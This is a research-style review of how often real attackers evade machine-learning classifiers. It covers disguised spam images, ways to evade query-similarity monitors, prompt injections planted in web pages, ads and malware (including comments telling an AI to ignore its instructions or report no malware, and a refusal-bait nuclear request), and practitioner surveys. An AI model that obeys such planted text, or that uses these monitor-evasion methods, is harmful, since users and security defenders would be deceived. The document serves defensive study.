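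Malèna might have been unable to find such pictures, so the team tested it on 200 adversarial examples made for Yahoo's model with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Yahoo's model missed all 200, but Malèna caught 196. The researchers conclude that the criminals probably used a fixed set of tricks rather than gradient descent.

That is probably right, but the search was narrow. It covered only pictures that passed all four detectors. A spammer on Tieba has to beat only Tieba's filter, and a change computed for one detector often fails on others, so the search would have missed most changes computed for a single detector. Spammers also have no reason to keep their changes invisible, as Biggio and Roli pointed out about attackers in general. A strong computed pattern would look like noise, and nearly half of the pictures had noise in them, so some of that noise could have been computed.

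The study also covers only two Chinese platforms in 2018. In a smaller search of Twitter, the team found 6 altered pictures among 80,000 images. They suggest that China's stricter rules give spammers there more reason to disguise their pictures.

### Getting feedback from Facebook

An account can still be banned or deleted after its pictures get past an image classifier. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted altered pictures. On Weibo, 399 of 472 such accounts were still active.

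Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe four layers of defence that a spammer on Facebook has to get through:

- **Automation:** is a program performing the action?
- **Access:** did the user get permission to post honestly, or is the account fake or stolen?
- **Activity:** does the account behave like a spammer's, for example in how fast it posts and whom it contacts?
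- **Application:** does the content itself break the rules?

The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are mostly in the last layer. The activity layer can catch spammers because they have to post much more often than ordinary users. Few people who see an advertisement for fake sunglasses buy any, so a spammer needs many posts to make money. She could post slowly and imitate an ordinary user, but this takes more effort and each post still earns very little. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore expect such spammers to be rare, and think the activity layer doesn't need to catch them.

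These layers hinder an attacker who needs repeated feedback. The automation layer is likely to stop her if she quickly submits hundreds of versions of a picture. If Facebook blocks a post, she usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask the user to prove she is human, or wait. The same post can also get different responses at different times.

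HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search, for example, relies on about ten correct answers in a row. If, hypothetically, one response in ten had nothing to do with the picture, all ten would be reliable only 35% of the time. A single misleading response can send the search into the wrong half. The attacker can repeat each query to check the answer, but this makes her activity look even more automated.

Query attacks are also easy to notice because each image is nearly the same as the one before. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) measured this with the Square Attack on a small CIFAR-10 network. Without monitoring, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials, after an average of 63 queries. With a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm when two were too similar, only 24 attacks succeeded before the alarm.

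An attacker can get around this monitor by submitting enough unrelated pictures between her queries to push the earlier ones out of its memory. When Eykholt and colleagues inserted enough of these pictures, nearly every attack succeeded, but each useful step took dozens of them. She could also spread her queries over many accounts if the monitor keeps a separate history for each user. Professionals would have little trouble doing this, since the largest Tieba campaign used 1,314 accounts.

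None of this hinders a transfer attack, which needs no feedback. The account of Facebook's layers explains why query attacks would be awkward there, but it gives no figures for how many attackers each layer stops.

### What incident databases count

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. Searching for "evasion" returned 2 results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. Such a search finds only reports that use the researchers' terms, so it would probably miss a news story about spammers who blur their pictures.

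MITRE's ATLAS catalogue grew from 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), to 42 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. An undated page from EC-Council, a company that trains security professionals, gives a total of 57. This growth doesn't show that attacks on classifiers are becoming more common, because MITRE reports that it switched to monthly releases and expanded its coverage of language models and AI agents, and that one project added more than 20 case studies. The catalogue also includes attacks that researchers staged, as Raff and colleagues' review of eight cases showed.

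ATLAS's ratings of individual techniques are more useful than its totals. Since September 2025 it has called a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The website PromptRiskDB republishes ATLAS data. Its page *White-Box Optimization* lists computing an adversarial example from full access to the model as "demonstrated". PromptRiskDB lists the broader technique of crafting adversarial data by any method as "realized". The broader technique includes changing inputs by hand. MITRE D3FEND's *Manual Modification* explains that an attacker may do this by trial and error until an input works.

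These ratings match what the two studies found. Criminals often alter inputs to get past classifiers, but there are few records of them using computed perturbations to do it. The two are easy to confuse because both count as adversarial examples. For instance, PromptRiskDB lists *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* as a real incident in which "adversarial examples were identified in the logs" of a commercial phishing detector. This appears to be the case that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, where the adversarial examples were mostly changes like blurred logos and missing names. A reader who knew the term only from image research might easily imagine invisible noise instead.

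### Face checks and malware scanners

Records of attacks on face recognition need similar care. ATLAS has a category for evading an AI model, and MITRE D3FEND's *Evade AI Model* lists deepfakes that fool a biometric check under it. A deepfake imitates a real person well enough for the check to accept it, and an attacker can make one without finding a weakness in a particular classifier's decision boundary.

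The Chinese tax fraud was of this kind. Eykholt and colleagues explain that the criminals used a phone modified to bypass its camera and feed faked video straight into the face-checking app. The app apparently let them try as often as they liked. Eykholt and colleagues consider this a real case of evasion, but closer to brute force.

A 2020 contest shows that criminals may have little need for gradients to evade malware detectors. Contestants had to get 50 malicious programs past a set of machine learning detectors while keeping the programs working. The winning team got all 50 past every detector, mainly by hiding each malicious program inside another program, a trick criminals could also use. One of those detectors, which had won the defensive half of the contest, stopped 77% of all the malware that contestants submitted.

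Some commercial filters are vulnerable to computed attacks, even though few such attacks have been documented. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, researchers altered sexual images so that an image model would identify them as pictures of dolls or teddy bears. Commercial AI image editors with filters against such material accepted the altered images for editing with high probability.

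### Why the records favour crude attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages that had left the phishing detector uncertain, so their logs would be a poor place to find a very good attack. An attacker does best when the detector confidently accepts a page as harmless, and the system never sends such a page to an analyst. Carlini and Wagner's attack can aim for that kind of confident error.

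The effect could be large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that phishers make 1,000 pages with crude tricks and 100 with computed changes. If the detector is uncertain about 10% of the crude pages and 1% of the computed ones, analysts will see 100 crude pages and one computed page in the log. Computed pages would make up 9% of the attacks but only 1% of the log.

The reviewers couldn't recognise a computed change for certain. Even if they could, and the 100 pages were a fair sample of all attacks, finding none would still be consistent with up to about 3% of attacks using such changes, at the 95% confidence level.

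Among computed attacks, query attacks would be easier to notice than transfer attacks because they involve many nearly identical submissions, as Eykholt and colleagues' monitor shows. A transfer attack may need just one submission. Carlini notes in *Adversarial attacks that matter* that real content filters allow only limited queries and malware detectors almost none. These limits push skilled attackers towards transfer attacks, which leave less evidence.

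A company could correct part of this bias by having people check a random sample of the pages its detector confidently accepted. This would give a better estimate of how many attacks get through, but it wouldn't show how the attackers made them. Apruzzese and colleagues call for better forensic methods to find that out. Seized attack software would be more direct evidence, because it could show whether the attackers had computed gradients.

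## Text planted in web pages and malware to mislead language models

Prompt injection is the placing of text in material that a language model will read, so that the model follows it. A phisher who blurs a logo has to guess what a detector will misread, but if the detector is a language model, she can write down the conclusion she wants and hope the model repeats it. This can work because the model receives its owner's instructions and the material it should examine as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them.

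Some prompt injections are adversarial examples in the full sense. A language model that labels scripts as malicious or harmless is a classifier. A malware author can add a comment, a line that the computer skips when it runs the script, without making the script any less dangerous. If the comment makes the model label the script harmless, the author has deliberately caused a classification error. The text that fooled Cylance's malware scanner worked in much the same way. Other injections are only closely related to adversarial examples. A web page that makes a model output nonsense instead of a summary stops the model from doing its task, but doesn't make it misclassify anything.

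Attackers need no mathematics to plant misleading text in web pages or malware, and they don't need the model's gradients or parameters. They can often copy a sentence that someone else has published.

### Eight pages in a million

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of how common planted text is. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, most of them variations on a few patterns, such as telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They searched for these phrases in about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites).

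The search produced 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which the team removed through grouping and manual review. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

The pages belong to only 285 hosts, an average of 34 pages each. Someone who runs a website can attach the same text to every page by adding a line to the server's settings. Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections, and people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements, placed another 17.6%. Only 1.8% came from visitors writing in places like comment sections, so strangers rarely seem to plant text on other people's pages, at least where a crawler can see it.

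Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The additional cases show more of the variety among injections, but they can't show how common injections are, because the team retrieved only servers that matched its search phrases.

Most of the text is repetitive. The researchers grouped near-identical wordings into templates, and 54 templates covered 95% of the injections. The most common template, which tells an AI to return random numbers, accounted for 3,504 injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who think that templates shared across websites "suggest organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues say that their data do not show coordination. Copying seems a simpler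 explanation, since a website owner who reads about the trick can quickly paste it into her own pages.

### What the text is for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent purpose. The counts add up to more than 15,387 because some injections had several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
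| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The study classes the largest group as offensive, which makes the web sound more hostile than it probably is. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have carried both disruptive and protective text, so much of the disruption is probably self-defence. An owner who doesn't want AI companies to collect her writing may politely ask them not to, and may also try to make the collected copy useless. One kind of injection does both, combining a demand for nonsense with a claim that anyone who trains a model on the site owes its owner something.

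Text planted to reveal AI visitors is usually harmless too. For example, an employer can hide an instruction in a job advertisement to include an odd phrase in the application. Human applicants don't see the instruction, so an application containing the phrase was probably written by an AI.

About 1% of the injections had plainly worse purposes. Of these, 157 contained instructions to run destructive commands, such as deleting files or database tables, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. The promotional text is closer to spam, and includes 48 attempts to make a hiring system favour a particular candidate.

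Even some of the destructive text may not be serious. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports a scan of several Common Crawl releases. Google searched for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model sort the matches by intent, and had people check the results. Besides malicious text, it found pranks, attempts to improve AI summaries or win better treatment from AI search tools, and text meant to keep AI visitors away. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Most of the text, including commands to delete a user's files, seemed to come from individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks. Google found few attempts to steal data and did not see significant use of the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

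The same scan found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of cases. At that rate the number would triple in a year, though two measurements are too few to establish a trend. Khodayari and colleagues found signs of slower change in planted text as a whole. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

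Google nevertheless expects the attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers can now use AI to automate their own work. Until recently, an AI system that obeyed planted text could do little for the attacker, but newer systems can act on a user's behalf. Google also does not expect a permanent fix. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from.

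### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted text works. They randomly chose 100 different injections, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and people read every answer. The models obeyed the planted text in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Format of the page | Obeyed the planted text | Failed with an error |
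|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot that keeps the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full code of the page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Everything the server sent | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did worst, obeying 8.0% of the time on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the larger groups.

The format in which a model receives a page matters because most planted text is invisible to human visitors. About 70% of it is in places that a browser never displays, and much of the rest is tiny, the same colour as the background, or covered by something else. A model that receives the page's code can detect that the text is hidden, which is a reason to distrust it. Converting the page to plain text removes this evidence, so the planted text looks like any other text on the page.

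The errors occurred mainly because the pages' code was too long for some models to process. They make the formats that keep the code look safer, since a model that can't finish reading a page can't follow the instructions planted in it. But they explain little of the difference between formats. In trials that did not end in an error, models still followed the planted instructions only about 1.4% of the time when given the full code and 0.3% when given everything the server sent.

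A more serious complication is that slightly over half of all the injections are in HTTP headers, the short notes that a server sends along with a page, and only the last of the four formats includes headers. In the other three, a model probably never received those injections, so some of its apparent resistance came from not seeing them.

The two models with private parameters, one of them GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six trials a model obeyed the planted text even after recognising it, for example by switching to German.

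These success rates probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. The team gave each distinct text equal weight, so jokes counted as much as serious attempts, and most of the texts were written for any AI that might read them. An attacker who knows the target system can tailor her text to it and perhaps test it first. The trials also measured only summaries. The researchers say that systems which carry out longer tasks could be more or less susceptible, and the harm would depend on what those systems are allowed to do. For example, an agent with access to a bank account could lose money.

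### Text addressed to an AI reviewer

Criminals have the clearest motive to mislead a language model when it decides whether to let something through. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained hidden text meant for an AI that checks advertisements. The text said that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and it repeated the word of approval several times.

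This is a real attempt at fraud, and it fits the definition of an adversarial example well because the advertisement is a scam whatever the reviewer concludes. Unit 42 calls it a "bypass" in a heading, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an ad checker in use. It rates attacks by the attacker's intent because defenders can rarely see which ones worked.

Malware authors have also planted text to mislead language models. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes a file that someone uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, in June 2025. The file contained text telling an AI to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Parts of the program did not work, so it may have been a trial run. According to TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*, Check Point gave the code to an AI analysis system, and the planted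 text did not mislead it.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports 84 malware samples containing text meant to mislead language models. Cisco's security group Talos collected the samples, which come from four families of malware, between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment falsely telling AI systems that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

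In Talos's tests, the best malware comments steered the language model's result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This is not directly comparable to the much lower 3.9% for web pages in plain text, which is an average over 100 texts, many of them written by people with no particular target. The chance of infecting a computer is presumably lower than 35%, because the language model is often only one part of a security product.

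Because the result varies from run to run, a defender could ask the model several times and raise an alarm if any answer is "malicious". If the runs were independent, an attack that works 35% of the time would mislead the model in all three of three runs only 4% of the time. Runs of one model on one file are unlikely to be independent, so the benefit would be smaller. The extra runs would also raise more false alarms.

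Planted text is always detectable in principle, as Fetterman argues, because a model can't follow instructions that it can't read. But a search program also has to recognise the text's purpose, and an attacker can make that harder by paraphrasing.

### A request that is meant to be refused

In the most unusual case, an attacker turned a safety measure against the defender. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used to download further malware in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script's author had added a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon.

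The group presumably wanted the model to refuse, as language models usually do with such requests, because a model that refuses may stop before it reaches the malicious part of the file. Most prompt injections are meant to make a model obey the attacker, but this one relies on the model following its own rules.

Nobody has shown that the planted prompt worked. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) calls it an attempt, and *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (BugsToday, 2026) notes that public reports name no model or product that it got past. ESET infers from the comment that the group expected the target to use AI in its defences, which seems reasonable.

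Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on how the security system handles it. A system that treats "no answer" as "nothing wrong" would let the file through. If the system instead passes refused files to a human analyst, the comment would draw attention to a script that might otherwise have seemed unremarkable. But Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* points out that waiting for a person takes time, which the attacker can use to finish the attack.

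ESET also mentions a malicious software package whose main file repeats one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times before the harmful code begins, apparently to use up the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, ordinary web pages were long enough to exceed this limit by accident and cause errors, which suggests that the danger is realistic for some models.

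### What keyword searches miss

Both scans of the web began with lists of phrases, so they could find only text that resembles injections researchers already know. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound for this reason. Their search could miss injections that are in languages other than English, use disguised spelling, or appear inside pictures. It could also miss websites that show an injection only to certain AI visitors and a harmless page to everyone else, including the crawler. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and other pages behind a login.

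Searching for suspicious phrases probably also makes the attacks look cruder than they are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright, but many of their search phrases were orders to drop earlier instructions, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. A seller could write an ordinary sentence claiming that independent experts rate her product the safest on the market. That might sway an AI shopping assistant just as well, and no list of suspicious phrases would catch it. Apruzzese and colleagues' search for altered phishing pages was similarly biased towards attacks that someone could recognise.

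Talos's collection of malware also depends on its search terms. Talos finds candidates using up to 24 filters, which look for traces of AI use in information about each file (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). One filter looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. The 84 samples therefore show that the technique exists and is spreading, but not what share of malware uses it.

### Pages found and attacks met

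A planted page can do harm only if an AI system reads it. A system that read a million random web pages would find planted text on about 8 of them. If it followed the planted instructions 3.9% of the time, it would do so about once in every three million pages, and the result would usually be some nonsense in a summary.

How much planted text an AI system encounters depends on which sites it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted text on the 10,000 most popular domains, where many users send their AI assistants. But rates were higher on job listings and shopping sites, including some of the more popular ones, so an AI that shops or looks for work would probably encounter planted text at an above-average rate.

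Malware that researchers collect may rarely have reached a victim's computer. Unit 42 gathered 405 samples with any link to AI, even just "ChatGPT" in the file name. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that only 12 of them turned up on real computers that the company protects. Other companies' customers may have encountered some of the rest, and it is possible that few of the 405 contained text meant for an AI to read. Still, a file on VirusTotal may be a researcher's experiment or an abandoned test, as the June 2025 file seems to have been.

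It is just as easy to underestimate the problem from a count of web pages. The scammer with the military glasses needed to mislead only the AI that checks advertisements, and her page would hardly register in a count of 1.2 billion. Job applicants who hide instructions in their CVs send them straight to the employer, so those CVs never reach Common Crawl. An employer would have to search its own files to find out how many applicants do this.

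## What practitioners report about attacks

Companies that run classifiers see inputs that outside researchers cannot collect. Several research teams have therefore asked the people who build or protect these systems which attacks worry them and which they have encountered. Most of these studies also cover poisoning, model theft and privacy attacks, so their headline figures are not specific to adversarial examples.

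### What organisations fear

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity, and asked each which attack on machine learning would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, so one must be wrong.) None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none of the organisations worked with cars or drones.

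The question was about how much harm an attack would do, so the ranking is weak evidence of how often attacks happen. One security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box" and thought attacks on models looked futuristic. But most of the organisations were poorly placed to judge, since 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and security engineers mostly couldn't detect attacks on those systems.

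Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners at small European companies for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. They asked each to draw a machine learning project and mark where someone might attack it. Five of the 15 didn't mention attacks on the model until the interviewers raised them, and seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability.

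One interviewee, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen ordinary criminals commit partly automated fraud by exploiting weaknesses in an AI system or in the procedures around it. The interviewee had not seen anyone approach such crime in a systematic, scientific way. These criminals probably didn't know that their methods had an academic name. This account is consistent with the crude phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found in a detector's logs.

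### Attacks that respondents describe

The best figures on experienced attacks come from Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners. They asked whether anyone had circumvented the respondent's AI systems or workflows, and 24 people (17.3%) said yes. Eight of them had seen it happen more than four times. The survey then asked for a short description, and most of the descriptions had nothing to do with fooling a model:

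| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion (adversarial examples) | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
| No description, or too vague to classify | 9 |

The 139 respondents reported three cases of evasion, but only one was clearly deliberate. In that case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In the other two, self-driving vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In one of the two poisoning cases, workers labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

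A better example of evasion appears elsewhere in the same survey, in an answer to a question about a privacy attack. The respondent had watched users try different comments to find out what set off the company's spam and abuse filters, then share what they learned. This is a manual query attack, much like the one Lowd and Meek automated for spam.

These figures are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often attacks happen. A respondent whose spam filter faces a million disguised messages a day counts the same as one who saw a single odd input in five years. Up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the number of reports.

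In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled 32 AI security incidents from published and newly collected reports. Many of the incidents happened because somebody had neglected ordinary good practice in security or privacy.

### A forecast of 30%

According to the software company BMC, the research firm Gartner predicted that through 2022, 30% of all "AI cyberattacks" would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Hiter (2021), in *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, gives the figure as 30% of *all* cyberattacks, a far bolder claim. BMC's narrower wording is probably the original, since VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* repeats it almost exactly.

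The narrower forecast, that 30% of attacks on AI systems would be of these kinds, could have come true with very few attacks. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 15 respondents described a circumvention clearly enough to classify, and five of the 15 cases (a third) were poisoning or evasion. Without the two doubtful vehicle cases, the share is 23%. The sample is too small to confirm the forecast.

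Whether the broader forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack with adversarial examples. Spammers and phishers had been disguising their messages to pass filters long before 2022. If every such message counts, the share of all cyberattacks could easily have been above 30%. The share was probably tiny if only computed changes count, since they rarely appear in the records of real attackers.

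VentureBeat also reports a Gartner survey in which 41% of organisations had experienced an AI security incident. Of those incidents, 60% were data compromises by an insider and 27% were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure. Breaking into a server that happens to run a model would presumably count as an infrastructure attack. The survey doesn't test either form of the forecast, because it doesn't count attacks that fooled, poisoned or copied a model separately.

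### How much access attackers have

In 2023 Grosse and a partly different team asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could access in one of their AI projects (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024). The figures below leave out missing answers, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
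|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

The team compared these answers with the requirements of six kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model theft, and two attacks on the privacy of training data. They conclude that all six threat models occur in practice, meaning that some real systems give outsiders the access each attack needs. This does not show that anyone has carried out the attacks. For evasion, 4.1% of the systems allowed a white-box attack, and another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but did not give them the parameters. Of the respondents, 25.1% said that outsiders could access nothing.

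Grosse and colleagues also argue that researchers overestimate what attackers can do. This is fairly clear for poisoning. In most of the papers they compared, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but most respondents took either much less or much more of their data from public sources. For evasion, the argument is about the number of queries. The last column of this table counts published black-box attacks by the fewest queries each needed.

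| Queries an outsider can make in total | Systems | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few systems set their limit in that range, but those with higher limits also allow enough queries for these attacks. About 24% of the systems allow at least 1,000 queries, which is more than half of those that allow any. An attack that needs fewer than 100, as the Square Attack often does on ordinary image networks, would stay within the limit on 29% to 44% of all the systems.

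The survey probably understates attackers' access in two other ways. It treats a company's clients as insiders, so a product that anyone can buy, like Cylance's malware scanner, may count as closed. Also, 48.1% of respondents start with a model someone else trained and adjust it on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as the substitute in a transfer attack.

But many of these systems differ from the ones researchers attack. Over half of the respondents worked with inputs that had 10 to 1,000 features, while a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. With fewer features, tiny changes add up to less. For a linear classifier with 100 features, a deliberate change moves the score about 10 times as far as a random change of the same size, compared with 55 times for the photograph. An attacker who can make large changes doesn't need this advantage.

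### Whether low concern is justified

Practitioners may worry little because they understand their own systems, or because they can't see the attacks. There is some support for both.

In the 2022 survey, about half of the respondents rated an attack in the next year as unlikely or very unlikely. Those who dismissed evasion mostly gave sensible reasons. Eleven said an attacker couldn't reach the inputs, ten cited how they used the model, and seven doubted anyone would bother. The later access figures make the first reason plausible for many systems. The researchers also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real ones, so they weren't answering without thought.

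But five of the people who dismissed evasion argued that their *training* data was safe, which does not protect a finished model from evasion. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, found more serious misunderstandings. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork without any mention of security. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning models. Only one had tested a model for such weaknesses before release, and none reported monitoring models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy or waited for customers to complain, which might reveal a large number of errors but would probably miss a few chosen carefully by an attacker.

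One interviewee's company offered its models through a public interface. The interviewee thought that adversarial examples would be possible only if someone got deep into the company's internal systems, but a customer could try them by sending queries. Another interviewee, who worked on military intelligence, said of attacks on models that "we see it all the time", but the published interview includes no example. This claim is hard to assess because nobody in the study reported monitoring for attacks.

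Mink and colleagues' sample also included people who forecast sales or predicted property values. A stranger gains little by fooling a sales forecast that only its owner reads, so a lack of monitoring may be reasonable there, though it is harder to justify for a model with a public interface.

In the 2022 survey, the 40 respondents who said they knew the subject rated the real attacks as more relevant than the other 99 did. This suggests that low concern doesn't come mainly from understanding the attacks, since people who know more would then worry less. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link between a background in security and concern, but its survey covered only 12 professionals. The link could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject.

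Five of the 12 professionals (42%) in Kakkad and colleagues' study had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so this figure doesn't measure how many had suffered attacks.

In the 2022 survey, the 40 knowledgeable respondents did not report significantly more circumventions than the rest, although they should have been better at recognising them. This is some evidence against the idea that many attacks go unreported because practitioners don't recognise them. But there were only 24 reports in total, most of them not about fooling a model, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

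So "they know their threats" seems about right for closed systems that nobody has much reason to fool. For exposed systems, a lack of reports means little until we know how likely the staff are to notice an attack. Suppose there is an even chance that someone attacked a system last year, and that the staff would notice an attack with probability q. If they noticed nothing, the chance that an attack happened anyway is

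$$\frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

A quiet year lowers the chance of an attack from 50% to 9% if q is 90%, but only to 47% if q is 10%.

In a 2024 study, Grosse and colleagues asked people how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, roughly what one would expect from people who don't know, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. They also asked, in the same questionnaire, about circumventions that respondents had experienced, but the paper doesn't include the answers.

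A company could measure q directly by having a separate team insert known adversarial examples into live traffic and counting how many the operators notice. The test should include crude changes as well as computed ones, because staff may notice one kind and miss the other. If operators at exposed companies caught most of the planted examples and still reported few real attacks, that would be strong evidence that such attacks are rare. If they caught almost none, the surveys would provide very little evidence about how often those systems are attacked.

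Pooling incident reports would be easier to arrange and would give researchers more information than one-line survey answers, but it can't settle the question alone, because companies can report only what they have noticed. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) say in *Position: A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* that nobody had yet proposed a way to collect such incidents, and they suggest a standard format for describing them.

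## How common attackers must be before they outweigh ordinary errors

A robust model makes more mistakes than a standard model on ordinary inputs and fewer on attacked ones. A company that doesn't know how often people attack its classifier can still calculate the break-even attack rate, above which the mistakes a robust model prevents outweigh the ones it adds.

### Equal costs

Raff and colleagues compare a standard model with clean accuracy A and a robust one with clean accuracy A − z, so z is the accuracy that the company gives up on ordinary inputs. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n, and an error on an attack costs c_a. The equation assumes that every attack fools the standard model, and that the robust model misjudges attacked inputs only as often as ordinary ones. The two models then cost the same when

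$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z).$$

The left side is the standard model's expected cost per input, and the right side is the robust model's. Rearranging gives

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n(1-p)\,z.$$

The left side is now the harm the robust model prevents from attacks, and the right side is the harm from its extra errors on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to Ap = z, so the robust model is better only if z is less than Ap. For a standard model with 95% accuracy and an attack rate of 1%, Ap is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well overall. Few robust image classifiers come that close to the accuracy of the best standard ones.

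The paper's second equation has c_n where c_n z should be. With equal costs, the printed version reduces to Ap = 1, which is true only if the model is perfect and every input is an attack. The 2023 preprint by Raff and colleagues has the same error, which doesn't affect the 94.05%. The paper also states that a robust model helps most when the standard model is least accurate, but its first equation implies the opposite if z stays the same. With equal costs, the saving per input is proportional to Ap − z, which grows with A.

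### Robust models that sometimes fail

Real robust models withstand only some attacks. Let R be the robust model's accuracy on attacked inputs and S the standard model's. The robust model then saves c_a(R − S) per attack instead of c_a(A − z), and the break-even condition becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{c_n}{c_a} \times \frac{z}{R-S}.$$

The left side is the number of attacks per ordinary input. Raff and colleagues' version is the case where S is 0 and R is A − z.

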